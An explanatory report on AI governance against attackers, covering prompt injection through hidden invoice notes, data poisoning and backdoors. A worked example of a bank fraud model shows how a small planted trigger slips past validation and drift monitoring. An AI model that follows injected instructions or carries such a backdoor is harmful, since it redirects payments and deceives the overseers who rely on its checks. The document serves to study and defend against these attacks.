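# Governing AI systems against deliberate adversarial inputs and poisoned data

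## Accidental errors, crafted inputs and poisoned data

AI governance is the rules, tests and oversight that organisations and governments use to try to keep AI systems reliable and to hold someone accountable when they fail. Many governance frameworks treat failures as accidents, such as a model getting a fact wrong or becoming less accurate as the world changes. But someone outside the organisation can also deliberately cause a particular wrong result by crafting what the system reads or planting false data for it to learn from. Misconduct by a model that no outsider has manipulated is a different problem.

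### The basic terms

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without anyone deliberately causing it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the team and got three different dates, all wrong. The company blames the way developers score models. Tests that count only right answers reward guessing, because a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and admitting ignorance has none.

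Drift is a gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate. (*What is model drift?*, by Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, instead uses the word for the loss of accuracy itself.) A model that forecasts a bakery's sales from past years' figures will become less accurate if the office block next door slowly empties. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data.

The remaining terms all involve an attacker. An adversarial input is anything that someone crafts and feeds to a running AI system to make it behave wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), gives the example of researchers who made sign-recognition software fail by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Adversarial inputs can also be simple to make. Investigators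 reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred images.

Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a system will learn from or look up, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In an early demonstration from 2008, researchers padded spam emails with long runs of words from ordinary mail and added them to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. The planted share of the data can be very small. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for training data and classifies poisoning a database that a model consults as a prompt injection technique. The wider sense is more useful here because the two look much alike to the victim.

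A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. Researchers have built face recognition systems that work normally until somebody puts on a particular pair of sunglasses or earrings. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the backdoor.

Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in content a language model reads, such as a web page or email, which the model then follows. The everyday example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has added invisible text that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. (NIST uses "prompt injection" for text typed by the system's own user as well, and calls the hidden kind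 "indirect".)

### Why prompt injection is possible

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces output by predicting the next token. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one sequence. Nothing in how the model works separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

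Older software had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that nothing a visitor types can become one. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw in language models to SQL injection. David C agrees that the two look alike on the surface but calls the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction between commands and data that databases make and language models do not, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw in language models.

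Chat software wraps each piece of text in markers that label its source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company trains models to rank those sources, with system messages first, then the developer, the user, and finally tools (whatever the model retrieves from outside). During training, the model earns a reward when it follows the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency to follow the ranking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

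*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an experiment showing how weak the labels can be inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different source markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker enclosed a passage. Since the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening, part of which was the model's own step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the score depended almost entirely on the style of the text. In other tests, text phrased like a user's request still registered mainly as user text when the marker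 identified it as tool output, as it would for an instruction hidden in a retrieved document.

Could better training remove the problem altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that someone tries to tell them apart using only the model's internal representations. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

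error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible method mistakes the source 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The overlap is certain for single words, since "pay" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. For the richer representations that a model builds from context, the paper assumes some overlap, which the gardening experiment makes plausible. The proof relies heavily on this assumption. It also does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead, which is an important limit in practice.

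### One wrong payment, four possible causes

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on AI systems, describes an assistant that reads a firm's supplier invoices and extracts the vendor's name, the amount and other details so that the firm can schedule a transfer. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or making payments, as well as producing text. Suppose the firm owes a packaging supplier €18,400 and the money goes to an account that is not the supplier's.

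A wrong account number on a processed invoice may be an accidental misreading. The scan is smudged across the number, and the model fills in a plausible one when it should have reported that it could not read the page. Nobody induced the error, and another smudged invoice would probably produce a different wrong number, or none.

Or the invoices may have changed. Over about a year, more and more suppliers adopt a template that prints the haulier's bank details where their own used to be. The firm tested the assistant on the old layout, and it still takes the number from the same place. This is drift, and it shows up as a slow rise in errors across many suppliers.

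The third possibility is a note in the invoice, perhaps in white text on a white page, that tells the assistant to pay a different account. *GreyZone* (2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, includes one in which an invoice names Contoso Ltd as the vendor and an injected note is meant to redirect the payment. In one run the assistant selected a payee called Alice, filled in a payment method and then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. The scenario does not count a payment awaiting confirmation as a successful attack. This is strict but fair, because a person can still stop the payment. It is less clear that a person would, since *A2AS* points out that firms cannot guarantee that employees will check invoice details at scale.

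Last, the invoice may be clean. The assistant reads it correctly and looks up the supplier in the firm's database, but somebody replaced the account number there three weeks earlier. Every component works as designed. Until someone corrects the false record, the assistant will also retrieve the wrong account number for every later invoice from that supplier, including genuine ones.

In all four cases, the firm's ledger shows the same entry, with the right supplier and amount but the wrong account. The remedies have little in common. A sharper scan fixes the misreading and retraining on recent invoices fixes the drift, but neither fixes the hidden note or the false record. If the accounts department treats the hidden note as a misreading and corrects only that payment, the sender can submit another invoice the next day.

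Retraining can even make a system easier to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent readings because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. An invoice assistant that learns from last month's invoices is vulnerable in the same way, because outsiders wrote them.

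### How NIST classifies attackers

Before a firm can defend the assistant, it needs a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. The NIST taxonomy provides categories for most of this. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It sorts attacks on both by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.

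Attacks on both kinds of system share three goals. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, for example with an invoice that sets the assistant a long and pointless task. An integrity attack makes the system produce the result the attacker wants, such as the redirected payment. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, such as the firm's list of suppliers and prices. For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

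Capabilities concern what the attacker can touch. The examples on the right apply NIST's categories to the invoice assistant and the software around it.

| Capability | Kind of AI | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Insert or change some of the training examples | Send doctored invoices that the firm later trains on |
| Model control | Both | Change the model's parameters | Publish a free model with a backdoor for firms to adopt |
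| Query access | Both | Send requests and observe the answers | Try out wordings on the firm's supplier chatbot |
| Resource control | Generative | Alter documents or pages that the model reads while running | Put a hidden note in an invoice |
| Testing data control | Predictive | Alter the item that the model is about to classify | Retouch a scan so that a fraud filter passes it |
| Source code control | Predictive | Change the training code or a library it relies on | Tamper with an open-source package |

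NIST's list of attacker capabilities for predictive AI has one more entry, "label limit", which is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. An attack may also require several capabilities. For example, to use a backdoor planted through data, an attacker must be able to influence the training set and later give the finished model an input containing the trigger.

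An attacker's knowledge of a system can range from white-box (everything, including its training data and design) to black-box (little or nothing, with at most the ability to send queries), with gray-box in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. The white-box category includes adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change the attack to suit it. Secrecy protects a system less than one might hope, because an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then use that attack on the real target. Recent black-box methods against classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

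Two of the four wrong payments fall outside the taxonomy because it excludes plain inaccuracy. The poisoned supplier record may also fall outside it. If the attacker got into the database with a stolen password, NIST would leave the break-in to conventional cybersecurity, even though the assistant's role in the wrong payment is the same however the attacker got in.

### Why attacks do not behave like errors

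Accidental errors happen by chance, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail and reuses them. Suppose the invoice assistant gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong and the firm receives 10,000 a year. The firm can expect about one bad payment a year, for an amount nobody chose. But that error rate applies only to the invoices suppliers ordinarily send. An attacker could try fifty wordings of a hidden note, find one that works and put it on every later invoice, with the amount set just below the level at which a manager has to sign.

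This search happens in practice. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A successful input may also be reusable. Researchers have found single small patterns that cause misclassification when added to most images, and that also work on networks of a different design.

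Vassilev and colleagues describe the same distinction as one between average-case and worst-case performance, and report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against attack. A later NIST publication, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also lists "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, separately from "security" monitoring, which checks whether it is safe from attack and misuse. An assistant that reads 9,999 out of 10,000 invoices correctly is working well, but that figure is very weak evidence that it is secure, because an attacker can write the kind of invoice it misreads and send it as often as is profitable.

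## What error-based risk frameworks check, and what they miss

An error-based risk framework is a set of checks for finding models that are wrong by accident. US bank regulators have published one since 2011, and it is detailed enough to show, check by check, what happens when someone has caused the error deliberately. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

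The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rest on a model's output. They trace this risk to the model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits, and to how much business depends on the model and for what purpose. They never mention attackers, tampering or cybersecurity. They do warn that even a sound model is risky if "misapplied or misused", but this seems to mean a bank using it for something its developers did not build it for.

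The guidance does not cover the invoice assistant, for reasons explained later, but it does cover a conventional model that scores payments for fraud. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* lists fraud detection, credit underwriting and stress testing among the uses that every major bank governs this way.

### A backdoor in a fraud model

Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on a million past payments, labeling a payment fraudulent if the customer reported it and legitimate otherwise. Over several months, an attacker opens a few dozen accounts and makes 300 payments that look like theft, from new devices to unfamiliar payees in the middle of the night. Each amount ends in 37 cents, and every payment carries the same odd reference. Nobody reports them, because the attacker controls the accounts at both ends. The bank adds the 300 payments to its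 training data as legitimate, and the model learns that payments with this reference and an amount ending in 37 cents are legitimate. The attacker can now use that combination as a trigger when emptying other people's accounts.

Whether 300 records would be enough depends on the model and on how rare the trigger is. Suppose they are, and the model now goes to the bank's validators.

The assessment of conceptual soundness examines and documents the model's design: the choice of variables, the assumptions and the selection of data. This catches developers' mistakes, such as including a variable that the bank learns only after a customer has complained, which makes a model look excellent in development but leaves it useless in practice. But the attacker made none of the design choices, and amount and payment reference are sensible variables for a fraud model. Where theory is hard to evaluate,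 the agencies suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. A ranking of the most influential variables, averaged over a million payments, would hardly change because of 300 poisoned ones, and a second model trained on the same payments could learn the same trigger. The agencies also want "effective challenge" from experts who are independent of the developers. Their independence protects well against wishful thinking, but they rely on the same labels as the developers. A validator could start to uncover the problem by asking how the bank knows that an unreported payment is legitimate.

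Held-out testing, which the agencies call out-of-sample and out-of-time testing, measures the model on payments that it did not see in training, including some from a different period. It is the standard way to find a model that has memorised its training data. It depends on the held-out payments resembling those the model will process in use. If none of the held-out payments contains the trigger, the backdoor is never activated during the test and measured accuracy does not change. Drawing the test set at random from the contaminated file does not help, because a 20% sample would contain about 60 of the planted payments, already labelled legitimate, and the bank would count the model's wrong approvals of them as correct.

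Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. Before launch, there are few outcomes to compare. After launch, it is the check most likely to register the attack, because the victims complain. If customers report 2,000 frauds a month and the model flags 1,800, it catches 90%. If an attacker then gets 20 triggered payments past it, the rate falls to 89.1% (1,800 of 2,020). The agencies expect banks to look for material errors and for persistent deviations beyond the banks' own thresholds. This approach suits errors that accumulate, but a one-point dip is unlikely to cross any threshold, although a bank that weighted its misses by value might notice sooner. Someone who read the 20 missed cases individually might well spot the 37 cents.

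Even then, the usual remedy could fail. The agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that performs badly. If the bank simply retrains on its updated records, it adds 20 triggered payments labelled as fraud to 300 labelled as legitimate, so the planted examples still outnumber the correctly labelled ones by 15 to 1.

Many banks buy models, or the data and parameter values that go into them. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design and development data, and to monitor whether it remains accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. These checks rest on the assumption that vendors' products fail through poor fit, so they will expose a product that was built for a different kind of customer or is out of date. If somebody planted the backdoor at the vendor, the bank runs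 the tests already described, with less information, and gets the same clean results. One trigger may also work at every bank that bought the model, so the attacker gains more from the same work.

### The drift alarm in numbers

The remaining component is ongoing monitoring, which the agencies describe as checking whether a model still performs as expected given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. These are all changes in the business or the world around it that cause drift, which monitoring is good at finding.

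The agencies prescribe no particular measure. A common one is the population stability index, which compares how records spread across a set of bins at two times:

index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Analysts usually treat an index value of 0.1 as the lowest worth investigating. If an analyst sorts the million genuine payments by amount into ten equal bins, each bin holds 10% of them. Adding the 300 planted payments to one bin raises its share to 10.027% and lowers each of the others to 9.997%. The enlarged bin then contributes 0.00000073 to the index, and the other nine contribute 0.00000008 between them. The total is about 0.0000008, roughly 120,000 times smaller than the 0.1 threshold.

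| Planted payments, all in one bin | Share of the training data | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.0000008 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.00008 |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 0.007 |
| 143,000 | 12.5% | 0.1 |

A more sensitive alarm would not solve this, because a new batch of a million genuine payments would differ from the old batch by chance and produce an index of at least 0.000009 on average. That is more than ten times the effect of the planted payments, so an alarm set low enough to catch them would go off nearly all the time.

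Binning by something other than amount does not help much. Suppose the bank happened to give the attacker's odd payment reference its own bin, and one genuine payment in the old million had used it. Payments in that bin would rise 300-fold, but the index would still be only about 0.0017. The index weights each change by the number of records involved, which is reasonable for drift, where a change that affects few customers usually matters little. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports more broadly that adversarial examples can come from the same distribution as the training data, which often makes attacks inherently difficult to detect.

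### Generative AI, agents and enforcement

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to determine suitable controls from their own risk management practices. A bank that used the invoice assistant would therefore find no guidance in SR 26-2 written for that kind of system.

The guidance is not enforceable either. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but reserve the right to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC added in a parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the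 guidance excludes.

The OCC has since gone further on its own, issuing a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. "Super intelligence" is now the agency's term, following an executive order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse". It observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

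Some of this guidance comes much closer to addressing attacks. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks may extend cybersecurity controls to the integrity of data and models, and may treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit). They may also monitor for rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. This framework sets no enforceable standards either, so it does not require any of these measures.

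The OCC describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and refers banks to the April guidance for other models. This leaves a gap, because a fraud model by definition has criminals as opponents but still falls mainly under the April guidance, which does not mention them.

### NIST's framework and its revision

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. It lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with others such as "safe" and "valid and reliable". In the security passage, reproduced on myctrl.tools, NIST names adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or at least degrade safely, and secure if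 it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

This definition of security fits a break-in better than it fits the attacks described so far. A supplier is authorised to send invoices, including one with a hidden note, and the fraudster with a few dozen accounts was authorised to make payments from them. NIST partly covers such cases by counting adversarial use of a model or its data under resilience. But the framework lists outcomes to aim for, under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and sets no minimum test for any outcome. One organisation might evaluate security by hiring people to poison a copy of its model, while another might run an ordinary penetration test on its servers and believe it had done the same job.

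NIST is revising the framework and has not published a version 2.0, although some websites, such as AI Security Wire, describe a "2.0 update" with a formal taxonomy of attacks. On its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says only that version 1.0 "is being revised". The only changes it has announced are unrelated to attackers: in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a companion profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

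NIST covers attacks in detail in documents other than its risk framework. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks, with comments open until 18 December. It has the same title as the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues but concentrates on agents. NIST is also drafting a cybersecurity profile for AI and a set of control overlays. An organisation that reads only the risk framework learns that data poisoning is a concern, but not how it works.

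### An audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to measure how much such frameworks leave out. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers reviewed three documents line by line: NIST's framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, and the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. Each researcher worked alone before the group compared results. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

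The researchers found 136 concerns, of which 78 were in the NIST framework, 30 in the British toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The largest group was 60 processes that were not defined well enough to carry out securely. Another 33 concerns involved ambiguous wording, such as NIST's undefined "acceptable limits". The researchers classed 31 as data vulnerabilities. For example, the British toolkit recommends mapping data flows but does not require it. The remaining 12 were controls that nobody could enforce as written.

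These counts are useful as a list of vague passages, but the headline percentages are much weaker. The researchers rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk score. Scores based on probability have other faults when an attacker chooses where to strike. The researchers then reported a "compliance-security gap" of 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the British toolkit, which they described as the share of risk each framework leaves unaddressed. But the paper's formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. It treats every concern as unaddressed, so the figure shows only how serious the researchers judged the concerns they had found to be.

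The figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives NIST's gap as 69.23% in one place and 56.41% in another, and the totals for NIST and ALTAI are swapped in one of its tables. Applying the formula to the risk levels in the text gives 63% for both NIST and the British toolkit, and 61% for ALTAI. The researchers may have used different cut-offs for the published percentages, but on these counts the three frameworks are nearly tied.

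Outside review was limited to four industry experts, who examined a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. At least three of the four had to agree for a finding to be kept, and the researchers dropped twelve concerns after the review. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test for concerns they had missed. No one attacked a system whose owner had followed one of the frameworks, which would be the most direct way to find out how well compliance protects a system.

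Another problem with the audit is that many of its examples involve no attacker. The researchers illustrate the dangers of poorly defined processes with Uber's fatal self-driving crash, the algorithm that predicted British students' grades in 2020 and IBM's cancer-treatment adviser. These are failures of accuracy, fairness or oversight, and a framework that fixed all of them could still fail to stop 300 planted payments.

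### Separate rules for security

The audit does not accuse the frameworks of failing at their original job. The British toolkit exists to protect people's data rights and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI, and problems arise when organisations adopt them as security guides. SR 26-2 could also reasonably leave out intruders, because banks have separate cybersecurity rules and separate staff to apply them. NIST's *AI Research* notes that AI systems share some security risks with other software. For example, access controls and logs can stop or expose someone who breaks in to edit a file, whether it contains training data or payroll records.

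Error controls also catch some attacks, though they weren't designed to. In an interview with GovCIO Media, published as *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, NIST's Elham Tabassi distinguished poisoning that degrades a model on all samples from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which is stealthier and affects only a small set. Ordinary accuracy tests have a good chance of catching the first kind. The spam filter that began blocking legitimate mail in 2008 would have failed such a test. A fraudster who needed 143,000 planted payments to create a backdoor would set off the drift alarm, and would probably give up or run out of accounts long before planting that many. To avoid these controls, a competent attacker has to plant little data, choose a rare trigger and use it sparingly, which limits how much the attacker can steal.

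SR 26-2 also encourages banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document them well enough to support repairs. If a bank discovers planted data, a good inventory can show which models were trained on it.

The defence is weakest against attacks that need no intrusion. The fraudster's 300 payments came from real accounts, with valid logins, through the bank's own app, so the security team has no break-in to investigate. The validators find an accurate model and stable data. SR 26-2 gives neither team a reason to make the checks that could catch the backdoor. The security team would have to look into how the bank labels its training data, or the validators would have to look into who owned the accounts behind 300 payments out of a million.

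## Estimating risk when an attacker chooses where to strike

A bank cannot afford every check that might expose a few hundred planted payments, so it needs some way to decide which risks to spend money on first. Security planners commonly use this formula:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence of success

They call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant puts the chance of an attack this year at 20%, the chance that it would work at 50% and the resulting loss at €100,000. The risk is €10,000 a year. A €3,000 control that halves the chance of success would cut that risk by €5,000, so it is worth buying.

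The formula belongs to probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that engineers first used to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied these methods to terrorism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended that use in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that using the methods this way can waste money and even make attacks more likely. Their argument also applies to someone who sends a doctored invoice, because it requires only an attacker who can learn and then choose.

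### Attackers who respond to the ranking

The chance of an attack can depend on what experts have written about it, unlike the chance that a pump will fail. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work, and so chooses the third. The attacker's use of the ranking has made it wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening.

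A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. Another attacker doesn't know which attacks will work, so they trust the defender's experts and attempt whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts turn out to be right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts could have produced the same ranking for both attackers, and the formula has no term for which kind they face.

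To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, an analyst also has to know how patient the attacker is. Suppose the odds of fooling a system change from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. An attacker who strikes as soon as the odds reach 50% waits an average of two days and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for odds of at least 90% waits an average of ten days and succeeds 95% of the time.

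### What the attacker can find out first

Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with a numerical example. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B, perhaps against different ports. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills 1 million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so it will choose the plan with the better odds.

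A conventional analysis is short. Since 60% beats 30%, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put everything into B.

Now suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and learn for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the attacker carries out B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, in which case the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance. The expected number of lives saved is:

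- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending both lightly: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The defender who concentrated on B had the correct odds for both plans but still chose the worse defence. They overlooked that the attacker would resolve the 60% chance to a yes or a no before acting, and would choose A if the answer was no.

The same numbers apply to two ways of attacking the invoice assistant. In plan A, the attacker emails the accounts department in a supplier's name and asks it to change the account number in the database that the assistant consults. The attacker has one chance and cannot know in advance whether the clerk will agree. In plan B, the attacker hides a note in an invoice. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can subscribe to it and test the note in private. A successful attack costs the firm €1 million, but the firm has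 a budget for catching and recalling wrong payments. Spending the whole budget on one route cuts the loss on that route to €100,000, while dividing it cuts the loss on each route to €200,000.

The table gives the firm's expected loss from a single attack under each defence, depending on what the attacker can test. An attacker who can keep trying does better than one limited to a single attempt, so the table understates the loss from repeated attacks.

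| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €600,000 | €720,000 | €720,000 |
| Only A | €600,000 | €612,000 | €450,000 |
| Only B | €60,000 | €180,000 | €342,000 |
| Both, lightly | €120,000 | €144,000 | €144,000 |

In the middle column, defending only B saves €540,000 and splitting the budget saves €576,000, as with the ports. But if the attacker can test neither plan, defending only B is better, because it still saves €540,000 while splitting saves only €480,000. Brown and Cox reach the same conclusion when the attacker can do some research but not enough to change its choice. Suppose research can move B's odds to 80% or 40%, and A's to 35% or 25%. B's worst odds are still better than A's best, so the attacker chooses B whatever it finds.

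The firm's choice therefore depends on whether an outsider can get a copy of the assistant to practise on, a factor the formula leaves out. Practice of some kind seems to be common. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), an article for the security company Akamai, reports that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, its tools and the limits of its guardrails before attacking.

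In the last column, the attacker can test both plans and chooses A if both would work. There is a 30% chance of an attack through A, a 42% chance of one through B (0.7 × 0.6) and a 28% chance that neither plan works and the attacker gives up. Every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so an undefended firm expects to lose €720,000, compared with €600,000 from an attacker who can test nothing. Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is lowest here because this is the only case in which an attack is not certain, but that reasoning applies to the number of attacks, not to the damage.

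### The defence of probabilistic methods

Ezell and colleagues, quoted by Brown and Cox, call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so estimating the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of a storm.

An analyst who had asked what the attacker could find out would have put the chance of an attack through B at 60% and through A at 40%, and would have seen that B was certain to work if the attacker chose it. With those inputs the formula gives the correct expected losses, so the multiplication was not at fault. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for instance with decision trees, but they object to letting experts supply three numbers without having to do that modelling.

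Ezell and a co-author, Andrew Collins, answered in a letter to the journal. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quote parts of it and respond. The letter calls it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot consider what they do not know themselves, and point to another example from their first paper, a made-up record of past attacks of two types:

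| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both skilled and ordinary attackers, but the defender sees only the top row, decides that type A is about four times as dangerous and strengthens the defences against it. Type A looked easier only because the skilled attackers nearly always used it. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, the success rate roughly doubles in each group. A firm that logs attacks on its AI system but cannot tell experts from amateurs could make the same mistake.

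Ezell and Collins also complained that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often. It is still fair to ask whether the alternatives would work on larger problems.

The letter's other evidence was a US military system for predicting political crises, which was required to be 80% accurate. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the system which found that simple models could come close to that standard by predicting a repeat of the previous period. Such a model misses every new conflict and the end of every old one. For an AI system that attackers rarely target, forecasting "no attack" every day would be just as accurate and just as useless.

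Brown and Cox's most sweeping claim is that experts predict the actions of political leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing. They cite research on political forecasting, which is of limited use for predicting ordinary fraud. An identity-checking service like ID.me can count how often people try masks or photographs, and can sensibly use the formula to plan for the next month. The formula is much less useful for a rare, expensive attack by someone who has done research, or for predicting where attackers will go once a new defence is in place.

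### Minimising the worst expected loss

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which does not require the defender to settle on one probability for each attack. The defender first lists all the combinations of attack probabilities that are consistent with what is known, called the uncertainty set. For the invoice assistant there are three, one for each column of the loss table:

- the attacker can test neither plan: A 0%, B 100%
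- the attacker can test B: A 40%, B 60%
- the attacker can test both: A 30%, B 42%

The defender then calculates the expected loss with each defence under each combination and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is lowest. This method doesn't require estimating how likely each combination is. The worst expected loss is €612,000 for defending only A, €342,000 for defending only B and €144,000 for splitting the budget, so the firm should split it.

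But if the attacker turns out to be unable to test anything, the firm that split its budget expects to lose €120,000, when it could have limited its expected loss to €60,000.

The method needs a complete list of cases and an estimate of the loss in each, and the list is the most likely source of error. If the firm leaves out a more damaging third way in, such as a backdoor in the model itself, the calculation will understate the worst case. If the firm includes every attacker it can imagine, however far-fetched, the most extreme one will determine how it spends the budget. Brown and Cox point out that the mathematics is often easier than for ordinary expected-value problems, which helps when there are hundreds of entry points instead of two.

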